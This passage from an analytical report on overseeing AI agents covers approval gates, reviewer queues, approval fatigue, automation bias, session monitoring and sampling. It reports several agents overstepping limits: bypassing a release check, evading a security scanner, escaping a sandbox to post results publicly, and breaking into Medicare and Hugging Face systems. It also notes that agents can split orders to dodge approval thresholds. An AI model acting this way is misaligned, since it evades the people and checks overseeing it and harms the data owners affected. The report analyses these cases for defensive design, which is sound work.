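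Checking fewer actions helps with both problems, which is another reason to sort actions into classes first. If only 20 of the 200 actions are risky enough to need the gate, the 3-second check adds one minute, and a false alarm rate of 0.5% interrupts about 10% of runs.

### Signs that a gate is failing

Many users avoid gates that require their approval. Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code normally asked users to approve each command. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of its active command-line users had written rules to let some commands through without asking. That share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week, and many of the rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off.

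Exceptions like these are easy to count, so a company should track how many are in force and how many actions use them. It can also give each exception an owner and an expiry date. If the number of exceptions keeps rising, the gate is probably too slow or raises too many false alarms. Forbidding exceptions without fixing the cause may push people to bypass the gate in ways that nobody counts.

The company can find those routes by comparing the gate's receipts with records the gate doesn't control. If the bank's statement shows 412 payments and the gate has receipts for 409, three payments bypassed the gate.

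Agents also look for ways around an obstacle. In one incident Anthropic describes, a safety check stopped a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Reviewers can find such attempts by looking at what the agent did after each denial in the gate's log.

Finally, a gate can fail even when each decision looks correct, because steps that look harmless individually can cause harm together. For example, an agent might split a €60,000 order into two €30,000 orders that need no approval.

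## Human reviewers and how many cases they can take

Gating, monitoring and sampled escalation all pass difficult cases to people, so the number of cases reviewers can handle limits all three. Most of the reviewers' work comes from false alarms. Suppose the company's agents in the earlier cost calculation make 10,000 supplier payments in a day. One payment in 1,000 is harmful, and the check misses 20% of the harmful payments and flags 2% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 8 of the 10 harmful payments and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only one alert in 26 is real. At five minutes each, the roughly 208 alerts take more than 17 hours to review.

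If harmful payments were ten times as common, the number of alerts would rise only to about 278. The false alarm rate affects that number much more. According to Anthropic, the quick first stage of Claude Code's gate has a false alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. The second stage changes these to the 0.4% and 17% given in the previous section. If a payment check had the same rates, reviewers would get about 860 alerts a day with the first stage alone and 48 with both.

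The extra 810 alerts would include one more harmful payment. Reviewing them at €5 each would cost about €4,000, which looks worthwhile to prevent a €20,000 loss. But the company would need almost 68 more hours of review a day, from people who stay attentive through hundreds of false alarms.

Srikumar and Nguyen report that cybersecurity analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. They also point out that reviewing an AI agent's work can require expertise. Someone checking how a bank's AI agent handled a new client has to tell a defensible judgement from a discriminatory one, so the bank can't simply hire temporary staff when alerts pile up.

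### How long a case waits

When a gate sends an action to a person, the action waits until someone is free and has made a decision. To estimate the wait, Besanson uses Erlang C, a formula that originally comes from telephone exchanges. It needs three numbers:

- λ is the average number of cases that arrive per hour.
- μ is the average number of cases one reviewer can complete per hour.
- c is the number of reviewers.

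The reviewers can complete cμ cases an hour between them, and they are busy for a share ρ = λ/(cμ) of the time. The average wait for a reviewer is:

W = P / (cμ − λ)

P is the chance that a new case finds every reviewer busy, and cμ − λ is the spare capacity. The wait therefore becomes very long as the spare capacity approaches zero. P comes from this formula, where r = λ/μ and T = (r^c / c!) / (1 − ρ):

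P = T / (1 + r + r²/2! + … + r^(c−1)/(c−1)! + T)

The system refuses Besanson's purchase orders of €50,000 or more after 600 seconds without a decision. Suppose 20 such orders arrive per hour and a review takes five minutes on average, so one reviewer can complete 12 an hour. With two reviewers, r is 1.67 and T is 8.33. P is then 8.33 / (1 + 1.67 + 8.33), or about 0.76. The spare capacity is 24 − 20 = 4 orders an hour, so the average wait is 0.76 / 4 = 0.19 hours, or about 11 minutes.

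| | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time reviewers are busy | 83% | 56% |
| Chance that an order has to wait | 76% | 30% |
| Average wait for a reviewer | 11 minutes | 67 seconds |
| Orders still waiting for a reviewer after 600 seconds | 39% | 2% |
| Orders without a decision after 600 seconds | 56% | 19% |

Only the last row matters to the company, because the 600 seconds include the review itself. Besanson considers escalation too slow when the average wait is longer than the time available, but this test is too lenient. With three reviewers, the average wait is only 67 seconds, yet the system would refuse almost one order in five.

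When reviewers are nearly always busy, a small increase in arrivals or review time can make waits much longer. If 23 orders an hour arrived instead of 20, the average wait for two reviewers would rise from 11 minutes to 56. If arrivals stayed at 20 an hour but each review took six minutes instead of five, the two reviewers could complete only 20 orders an hour, and the queue would keep growing.

These results depend on several assumptions. Orders arrive independently, at a steady average rate. Reviewers all work equally fast and never take a break. Review times vary widely, and about 14% of reviews take more than ten minutes, not counting any wait beforehand. Every order also stays in the queue until someone reviews it. In practice, refused orders would leave the queue and the others would wait less, so the figures for two reviewers are probably too high.

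The assumption about arrivals is the most likely to fail, because agents often work in batches. Suppose an agent submits 20 orders at once and each review takes five minutes. Three reviewers can decide on six orders within ten minutes, and the system refuses the other 14.

### What to do when the queue is too slow

Adding a third reviewer cuts the share of late decisions from 56% to 19%, but adding a fourth only cuts it to about 15%, because most of the remaining delay comes from long reviews. After the third reviewer, extending the 600-second limit helps more, if the orders can wait. With three reviewers and a 30-minute limit, fewer than 1% of decisions would be late.

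The company can also narrow the trigger so that fewer cases go to people. If it raises the threshold from €50,000 to €80,000, nobody will review the orders in between. Besanson suggests telling the agent the rules so that it proposes fewer orders that need approval. Halving the number of those orders would cut the average wait with two reviewers to about 63 seconds, slightly better than adding a third reviewer. But an agent that knows the threshold could split orders to stay below it.

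A third option is to refuse every flagged case without asking anyone. In the cost calculation, wrongly blocking a payment cost €15, so refusing all 208 flagged payments would cost about €3,000 a day. Human review would cost about €1,000 a day, plus €20,000 for each harmful payment the reviewers approved. Even if they never refused a good payment, review would be cheaper only if they missed fewer than about one in 80 of the harmful ones. The experiments below suggest that few reviewers are likely to be that accurate. Refusing every flagged case is a poor choice if a wrong refusal does serious harm, as when a bank refuses someone a loan.

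Finally, the company can make the action reversible. If a supplier accepts free cancellations for 24 hours, the order can go out at once and someone can review it later that day. This gives reviewers a later deadline for each case but doesn't reduce their work, so they still have to complete cases at least as fast as new ones arrive.

The company shouldn't approve orders automatically when time runs out. With two reviewers, more than half of the large orders would go out without a decision, and the share would rise as the reviewers got busier. A malfunctioning agent that submitted hundreds of bad orders would fill the queue, so most of them would go through. Besanson therefore concludes that approval by default disables the control under load, the opposite of the effective oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires. Refusing by default, a form of failing closed, delays good orders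 too, but people complain when their orders don't go out, so the company soon learns it has too few reviewers.

### Approval fatigue

The queue formula counts every decision as done, no matter how carefully the reviewer made it. Reviewers can always shorten the queue by approving cases without reading them. People who have to approve many requests also tend to pay less attention over time, which is called approval fatigue.

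Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests in Anthropic's March 2026 figures and 97% in its August figures. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they don't approve everything they see. A plan may be easier to judge than a single command, and users see fewer plans.

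Anthropic's experiment in the previous section provides better evidence. Its paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop supports an assumption Turan had to make, that reviewers get worse with volume. Adding the testers to the automatic gate would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused just six commands that the gate would have allowed.

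Users also try to avoid approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and finds that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't tell users enough to decide. For example, approving the command "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code the script contains.

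*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much better people decide when they get more information. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

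The researchers recruited 80 volunteers, divided them among four versions of the approval screen and asked each to decide on 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
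| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but decisions took roughly twice as long as with the short description. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, and reviewers who see one real problem in 26 alerts may be less watchful.

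If the company's reviewers also missed 24% of the harmful payments they saw, they would approve about two of the eight that the check flagged. The check missed two more, so about four of the ten harmful payments would go out. Giving reviewers better information also makes the queue longer. If it doubled the time to review a purchase order to ten minutes, three reviewers could complete only 18 an hour and would fall behind.

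### Automation bias

Reviewers can also be too willing to accept a machine's recommendation, even when they have evidence against it. Researchers first studied this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

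The effect was much smaller in a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could change their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In 29 others, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Time pressure made the errors caused by wrong advice larger but not more frequent.

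The 7% isn't directly comparable with the mammogram results, because it counts all assessments, including those where the advice was right. The experts also made their own estimate before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them. A company could copy this by showing reviewers the case before the agent's recommendation, though these two experiments don't isolate the effect of that step.

The effort of disagreeing also affects how many errors reviewers catch. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong suggestion, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. An approval screen that takes one click to approve but asks for a written reason to refuse would probably have the same effect.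 In the study, people who were sceptical of AI found more errors, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. So no single figure will describe a company's own reviewers.

### Responsibility without the means to intervene

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, is a study of what people need to oversee AI agents. It draws on fieldwork that included a computational biology laboratory where researchers test how well agents do ordinary lab work. Passi and Singh give four conditions for effective oversight: people must know what the agent can do and how it fails, observe its work closely enough to notice a problem, have control over what it may do, and be able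 to intervene in time. They argue that developers mostly provide ways to intervene, such as approval requests and pause buttons, which are of little use to someone who can't tell when to intervene.

One of their cases shows why observing the work matters. The lab asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result passed the lab's test. The researchers found the error only when they examined how the agent had reached the result.

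But examining an agent's work can take a long time. Passi and Singh mention a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, reading them takes half an hour, six times as long as the reviewers in the queue example spend on an order. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing people a few signs that reveal a failure quickly. In another of the lab's tasks, a researcher plots the positions of a fly's left and right legs. A walking fly moves its legs in turn, so if the lines don't alternate, the analysis has gone wrong.

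Reviewers who lack these conditions can still get the blame. Passi and Singh use researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the responsibility for a failure that others largely caused, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Suppose a purchasing manager has five minutes per order and sees only the amount and the supplier's name. If she approves a fraudulent order, the record shows her name, although the company set the pace and the software vendor designed the screen.

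Passi and Singh don't measure how often this happens, and a laboratory that tests agents is an unusual workplace. But the experiments above support their claim that a person's presence isn't enough. They recommend that organisations give reviewers dedicated time, training and staff. The organisation should also state who may stop an agent, withdraw its logins or demand that it redo the work.

### The case for keeping human approval

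The evidence against human review doesn't show that automatic checks should replace people everywhere. Some of it comes from people with little at stake making quick decisions about routine requests. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its automatic gate does better than human reviewers.

People do better in other settings. In a randomised trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists used a language model called AMIE to assess patients. They reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of its responses. The cardiologists, who were specialists working in their own field, usually noticed such errors, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with the model than without it. The 6.5% is their own count, so it may leave out errors they didn't notice.

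Asking about every action can also work better than relying on rules set in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who were asked about every action blocked about 60% of these seven. Those who set rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points fewer.

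The standing rules mostly failed because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when the assistant asked. They saw fewer requests but didn't judge them more carefully. When people reviewed actions one by one, they approved 40% of the excessive ones, but that figure overstates the harm. It includes a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of them allowed and many users might welcome. Without that call, the share is 32%.

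The strongest reason to keep people involved is that some questions are about what a person wants. Most of the mistakes Anthropic's gate made were about whether the user had agreed to an action. The user can answer that directly if the question makes clear what will happen.

Human review is also worth paying for when a wrong refusal is expensive. Refusing every flagged payment was the cheapest option when a wrong refusal cost €15. If reviewers miss 24% of the harmful payments but approve all the good ones, human review becomes cheaper once a wrong refusal costs more than about €200. Wrongly refusing a hospital's payment for a drug or a customer's payment for a house could easily cost more than that.

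This favours having people make a few important decisions, with enough time and information for each. A manager might approve an agent's purchasing plan for the week and any order above €50,000, and leave the rest to fixed rules. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems even when its automatic gate is on.

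## Out-of-band monitoring: checking without delaying the action

A gate makes an agent wait whenever the check is slow or the reviewers are busy. Out-of-band monitoring lets the agent keep working, and the check runs at the same time or afterwards. It usually can't stop the first bad action, so the company has to notice that action soon enough to limit the damage.

### From record to response

Monitoring has five stages: record, collect, judge, alert and respond. For the company's coding agent, they might work like this:

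1. Software records each command the agent runs, each file it changes and each result it gets back. The record goes straight to storage that the agent can't write to. This matters because some coding agents inside OpenAI can read the code behind its safeguards and try to change it, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*.
2. A central system collects the records and puts them in order. This is harder when other companies run some of the tools. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that the data on a bank's agents is spread across organisations that don't share it.
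3. A rule, a classifier, a model or a person judges whether the agent's behaviour looks wrong.
4. If it does, the system alerts someone and shows them the relevant part of the record.
5. That person, or a program, responds, for example by stopping the agent.

### Where the time goes

All five stages add to the detection delay. Suppose the coding agent acts every two seconds and does something harmful at 14:00. The times in this table are invented.

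| Part of the delay | Time | Further actions by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The record waits for the next transfer to the central system | 2 minutes | 60 |
| A model judges it | 30 seconds | 15 |
| The alert waits for someone to open it | 15 minutes | 450 |
| That person reads the record and decides | 10 minutes | 300 |
| They find the right controls and stop the agent | 2.5 minutes | 75 |
| Total | 30 minutes | 900 |

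People account for 27.5 minutes of the 30-minute delay. A model that judged the record instantly would prevent only 15 actions. If a program stopped the agent as soon as the model raised the alert, the delay would fall to 2.5 minutes and the agent would take 75 more actions instead of 900. Most of those 900 may be harmless, but some may build on the first mistake and make it harder to undo.

Fifteen minutes is also optimistic outside working hours. If an alert arrives at 18:00 on Friday and nobody opens it until 9:00 on Monday, the agent has time for more than 113,000 actions.

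Some monitors read a session only after it has ended, which adds an easily overlooked delay. If a harmful action occurs in the first minute of a four-hour session, the monitor doesn't start checking it until almost four hours later.

### What a gate on single actions can't do

An out-of-band monitor can run slow, thorough checks because no action waits for the result. The 33-second monitor in *The Agent Knew* would be very disruptive as a gate on every step, but causes no delay out of band. The company could even run an hour of software tests on each batch of code changes.

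A monitor can also read a whole session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model got past the scanner in a series of steps that could each look acceptable. The model stated in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning that it was trying to avoid the scanner, so a monitor that read the whole session could have found the evidence.

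A gate can also keep a record of earlier actions, as Errico's specification requires, but it has to allow or block each action before later ones happen. An agent that copies customer files to a temporary folder may be making a backup. If it tries to upload the folder ten minutes later, a gate with that record could still block the upload. A monitor can go back and reassess the copying, then search for other sessions that began the same way.

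Some problems only become visible across many decisions, and a reviewer looking at any one of them would have no reason to suspect a trend. Suppose the company's agents make 1,000 code changes a week, and the monitor normally flags 2% of them, or 20. If the flags are independent, the weekly number has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. The company could set an alert for 34 or more flags, which is more than three standard deviations above the average. If a new version of the model raised the rate to 3.5%, the monitor would flag about 35 changes a week, which would usually be enough to trigger the alert.

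Small drifts take time to detect. If the company applied the same rule to every 100 changes, or half a day's work, it would need at least seven flags, and the faulty version would reach that number less than one time in ten.

### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. A model called GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session, including the agent's reasoning and the output of its tools. It assigns a category and a severity, and people review the suspicious cases. Tarre reports these figures from the first five months:

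| | OpenAI's figures |
|---|---|
| Traffic covered | More than 99.9% |
| Time to review | Within 30 minutes of the end of a session |
| Sessions monitored | Tens of millions |
| Moderate-severity alerts | About 1,000, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests |
| Highest-severity alerts | None from real sessions |

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, far fewer than the 208 in the payment example, and reviewers can examine that many carefully. In one of the flagged cases, an agent that had been refused access tried several ways around the restriction before it found an approach that complied. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this. Rewriting them made such incidents less common but didn't end them.

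These figures don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many sessions deserved an alert. Suppose all 1,000 alerts were justified. If 1,100 sessions deserved one, the monitor missed 9% of them, but if 10,000 did, it missed 90%. The absence of highest-severity alerts is hard to interpret for the same reason. That level is meant for rare cases such as an agent scheming against its operators, and there would also be no alert if the monitor missed such a case.

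OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported as a problem, which is some evidence that it works. If there had been 30 such reports, the rule of thumb used earlier (three divided by the number of cases) would put the miss rate for similar cases below 10%. But employees can report only what they notice, and the cases they overlook may also be harder for a monitor to catch.

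The monitor also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI says the test is easier than real use in several respects. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic and says it would need more targeted tests to do so.

The uncovered traffic matters out of proportion to its share. If OpenAI counts traffic in sessions, 0.1% of 20 million would be 20,000 uncovered sessions. The uncovered traffic comes mainly from custom or local setups, so it may differ from the traffic the monitor reads.

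OpenAI wants to shorten the review time and says faster reviews could eventually allow checks before actions run. The monitor would then be a gate, and its speed and false alarms would affect every user. The monitor also depends on reading the agent's reasoning, and future models may not write down their reasoning in a form a monitor can follow.

### A monitor that can pause the session

In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that follows a session while it runs, which it built after problems with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it and used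 the idea in their own entries.

A review after the session would have come too late to keep the results private. But the model had been trying to get out for an hour, and a monitor following the session could have stopped it during that time.

The new monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a limit set by the user or OpenAI. When it finds one, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The action that triggered the pause may already have taken effect, as with ordinary monitoring, but any later actions have to wait for a person, as they would with a gate.

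This arrangement removes the human response time from the detection delay. If the user is asleep, the session stays paused until morning, which delays the work but does no further damage. In the cost model, h, the share of the loss that can't be recovered, should fall. It won't fall to zero, because a single action can do irreversible harm before the monitor reacts.

OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI gives no counts and the model doesn't always behave the same way in a replay. One miss was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end in its environment. The command timed out before it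 ran, so the low rating may partly reflect luck.

OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards, though the monitor is one of the main ways it would detect one. It made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

Alerting only the user may also be a mistake. The user knows what the task was but also wants it finished, and may become careless after several false alarms. If the model has tried to cross a security boundary, the alert should go to a security team as well.

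### Two incidents and their delays

Meta's internal agent exposed user and company data for two hours, in an incident that Srikumar and Nguyen date to March 2026. An alert and response within five minutes would have cut the exposure time by 96%. Whether that would have been enough depends on who could see the data and whether anyone opened it in those five minutes. If only a few employees had access, faster monitoring might have prevented nearly all the harm. If outsiders had access, someone could have copied the data within seconds, and the company would have needed a gate on any action that widens access to data.

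The second incident took much longer to come to light. In June 2026, OpenAI asked a model under training and evaluation to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without authorisation. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI has found no evidence that the model opened anyone's medical records.

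Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the Australian government released. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare.

| What was happening | Australian dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hadn't yet found the activity | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knew but hadn't told the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
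| OpenAI's email waited in an inbox for public tip-offs | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| Services Australia investigated and confirmed the weakness | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

The total delay was 88 days. For up to 54 of those days, nobody at OpenAI had noticed the activity in the records. The company found it only because it began reviewing past sessions after its agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July. People were responsible for nearly all the remaining delay. The news reached the prime minister's office four days after the confirmation.

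Even a review within 30 minutes wouldn't have prevented the model from reading the files. But it could have let Services Australia fix the weakness in June, instead of leaving it open for almost three months to anyone else who found it. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agrees that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach.

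A monitor that could pause the session might have prevented the breach. The agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency before it turned to the Medicare portal, and a pause after that attempt would have kept it out of Medicare's files.

Only a gate on the agent's internet connections could have been expected to stop the first unauthorised request. The agent had a good reason to visit the portal, which publishes the kind of statistics it was looking for, so a simple gate, such as a list of approved websites, would probably have let it in. To stop the request, a gate would have had to distinguish an ordinary request for published figures from an attempt to get at something else. For training, it might be safer to give the agent saved copies of public pages instead of a live connection.

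Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, a Polish news report. He said these changes had allowed OpenAI to notify the New South Wales government of another break-in within 48 hours. This seems to be the intrusion that The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* dates to June. If so, the 48 hours began when OpenAI discovered the break-in, more than three months after it happened. Response times are comparable only if they are measured from the same starting point.

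### The cost and privacy of logs

Storing records is usually much cheaper than reading them. Suppose the company runs 100 coding sessions a day, each with 7,200 actions and about 4 kilobytes of text per action. That produces about 2.9 gigabytes a day, or half a terabyte over six months. At an assumed €20 per terabyte per month, storing six months of records costs about €10 a month. Each session contains about 7.2 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). If using a model costs €1 per million tokens, reading every session once costs €720 a day, or about €22,000 a month.

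Monitoring a session while it runs can take far more compute than reading the record once at the end. If the monitor rereads the whole record every ten minutes during a four-hour session, it makes 24 passes over a growing text and reads 12.5 times as much in total. It can avoid most of this rereading by keeping a summary and reading only what is new, but it may then miss a connection to an early detail that the summary left out.

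Srikumar and Nguyen think it is impractical for a bank to log every step that every agent takes, and recommend keeping only records that are detailed enough to be useful. That is reasonable for low-risk work. The Medicare incident is an argument for keeping more records for agents with access to the internet or to sensitive systems, because in August OpenAI could find the activity only by going back through records from June.

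Reviewing old records in a hurry is expensive too. The week before Kwon appeared at the Australian inquiry, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated processors to review some 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations.

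Monitoring can take less computing if a lighter judge does the reading. Srikumar and Nguyen mention that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for one of its safety checks from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged.

Full records also create a privacy risk. A coding agent's log may contain passwords, and a customer-service agent's log may contain medical or financial details, so anyone who can read the logs may see information that most employees aren't allowed to see. OpenAI limits this risk by showing people only the sessions that its monitor flags as problematic. Srikumar and Nguyen advise deciding in advance what to log, who can see it and how long to keep it.

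These aims can conflict with later investigations. If software removes names and passwords before storing a record, a reviewer may be unable to tell whose data an agent opened. As a compromise, the automatic judge could read the full text, while the system stores a version without the sensitive details for everyday use and keeps the original encrypted for a limited time. Opening the original could require two people to agree.

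### Stop, revoke, reverse, notify

If an alert is real, the agent has to be stopped. A program can stop it before a person reviews the alert, provided that a mistaken stop does little harm. That is true of a coding agent, but abruptly stopping an agent halfway through moving customer accounts could leave half of them in the wrong place, so that agent needs a safe point at which it can pause.

Stopping a session doesn't take away the agent's access. Other copies of the agent may be using the same login, and a job the agent scheduled earlier may still run. Whoever responds should therefore revoke the agent's logins and cancel its scheduled jobs. If the agent has come across anyone else's credentials, the owner has to replace them.

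The next step is to reverse what the agent did, where possible. Responders should save the full record first, because restoring files can destroy evidence. They also need to find out how far the problem extends, which can take much longer than stopping it. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still working this out two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The company had just announced that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, but declined to say when.

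Anyone affected by an incident needs to hear about it early, even if the facts are incomplete. Kwon said OpenAI had waited to contact Services Australia because it wanted to understand more first. He told the inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Despite the delay, OpenAI's first message, an email of 10 September, was incomplete. In it, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

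OpenAI's staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for their counterparts at the agency, according to TVN24. A company should have named contacts at its important partners, and should phone them if nobody confirms receiving a message. It should also decide who outside the technical teams has to know, such as lawyers, regulators and the people whose data was involved.

### Signs that monitoring isn't working

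People usually notice a broken gate because it blocks work or lets something obviously forbidden through. But a monitor can stay broken for months without anyone noticing, since the agent keeps working and people take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong.

Unread alerts are the easiest sign to measure. The company should track the average and longest waits before someone opens an alert. Unread emails were part of the failure at Knight Capital. Services Australia's team checked its inbox for tip-offs once a day, so even a clear warning could wait until the next check. An urgent alert should go to a specific person, then to someone else if that person doesn't respond within a few minutes.

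Missing logs can be hard to notice. If the software numbers each record, a jump from 5,210 to 5,260 shows that 49 are missing. Numbering doesn't help with an agent that never sends records, so the company should also compare the list of agents in its logs with the list of agents that have logins. Each agent can also send a short signal every minute to show that its logging works. For high-risk agents, a program can suspend the agent's access when the signal stops, so that the monitoring fails closed.

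The last sign is that people see an alert but can't act on it. An analyst on the night shift may recognise that the payment agent is malfunctioning but need a finance director's permission to stop it. The company should let whoever is on duty stop an agent without asking first, and should not penalise them for a reasonable mistake. It can test this by asking the person on duty one weekend to show how they would stop the payment agent using their current login.

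## Sampling that escalates when it finds a problem

In the previous section's example, having a model read every coding session cost about €22,000 a month. Two different designs, both called sampled escalation, can cut that bill. In one, the company has the model read a random selection of sessions and increases the number after it finds a bad one. In the other, a cheap check screens every session and passes only the suspicious ones to the expensive model. A random sample measures how often things go wrong, but it leaves out most harmful actions. A screen examines every action and can catch far more of the harm, but its results don't show how much it missed.

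### What a random sample can do

If a company checks a random 1% of its agent's actions, any given harmful action has a 1% chance of being checked. If the check misses 20% of the harmful actions it examines, the chance of catching that action falls to 0.8%, and a better check could raise it to at most 1%.

A fault that keeps recurring is easier to find. If 1% of actions are sampled, the chance that the sample includes at least one harmful action is 63% after 100 harmful actions and 95% after 300. Srikumar and Nguyen note that network security teams turned to sampling when they could no longer log everything, recording, for example, one packet (a small unit of data) in 1,000. Such a log will show a flood of millions of hostile packets but will almost certainly miss an isolated one.

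The sample also measures how common harmful actions are. By the rule of thumb used earlier, about 3,000 clean checks show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If an agent pays 2,000 refunds a day and the company checks 1% of them, it takes five months to collect that many. If the check misses 20% of harmful actions, the company needs 3,750 clean results instead.

So random sampling is mainly a way to measure. As the cost comparison showed, it is never the cheapest way to prevent harm, but it can show what the other checks missed if the sample includes actions they passed.

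### Dodge's plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published a rule for moving between full checking and sampling on a production line. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, reviews the plan and its many successors. Suppose a company applies it to an agent that pays 2,000 small refunds a day, and a reviewer corrects any wrong refund found in a check before the money goes out. The plan has three steps:

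1. Check every refund until i in a row are correct.
2. Then check only a random share f of the refunds.
3. As soon as one of the checked refunds is wrong, return to step 1.

If a share p of the refunds are wrong, the average share the company checks in the long run is:

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

The term (1 − p)^i is the chance that i refunds in a row are correct. It is close to 1 when errors are rare, so the company checks little more than a fraction f of refunds, and it approaches 0 as errors become common, so the company checks nearly all of them. The table uses i = 100 and f = 0.05.

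| Refunds that are wrong | Average share checked | Wrong refunds per day | Wrong refunds paid per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 12.6% | 20 | 17 |
| 2.5% | 40% | 50 | 30 |
| 5% | 90% | 100 | 10 |

As errors become more common, the number of wrong refunds paid rises at first and then falls, because the plan spends more time in full checking. It peaks at an error rate of about 2.5%, when wrong refunds that get paid make up 1.5% of all refunds. Dodge designed the plan to guarantee such a limit even when p is unknown. At low error rates, though, the plan prevents very little. When 1% of refunds are wrong, the company still pays 17 of the 20 wrong ones.

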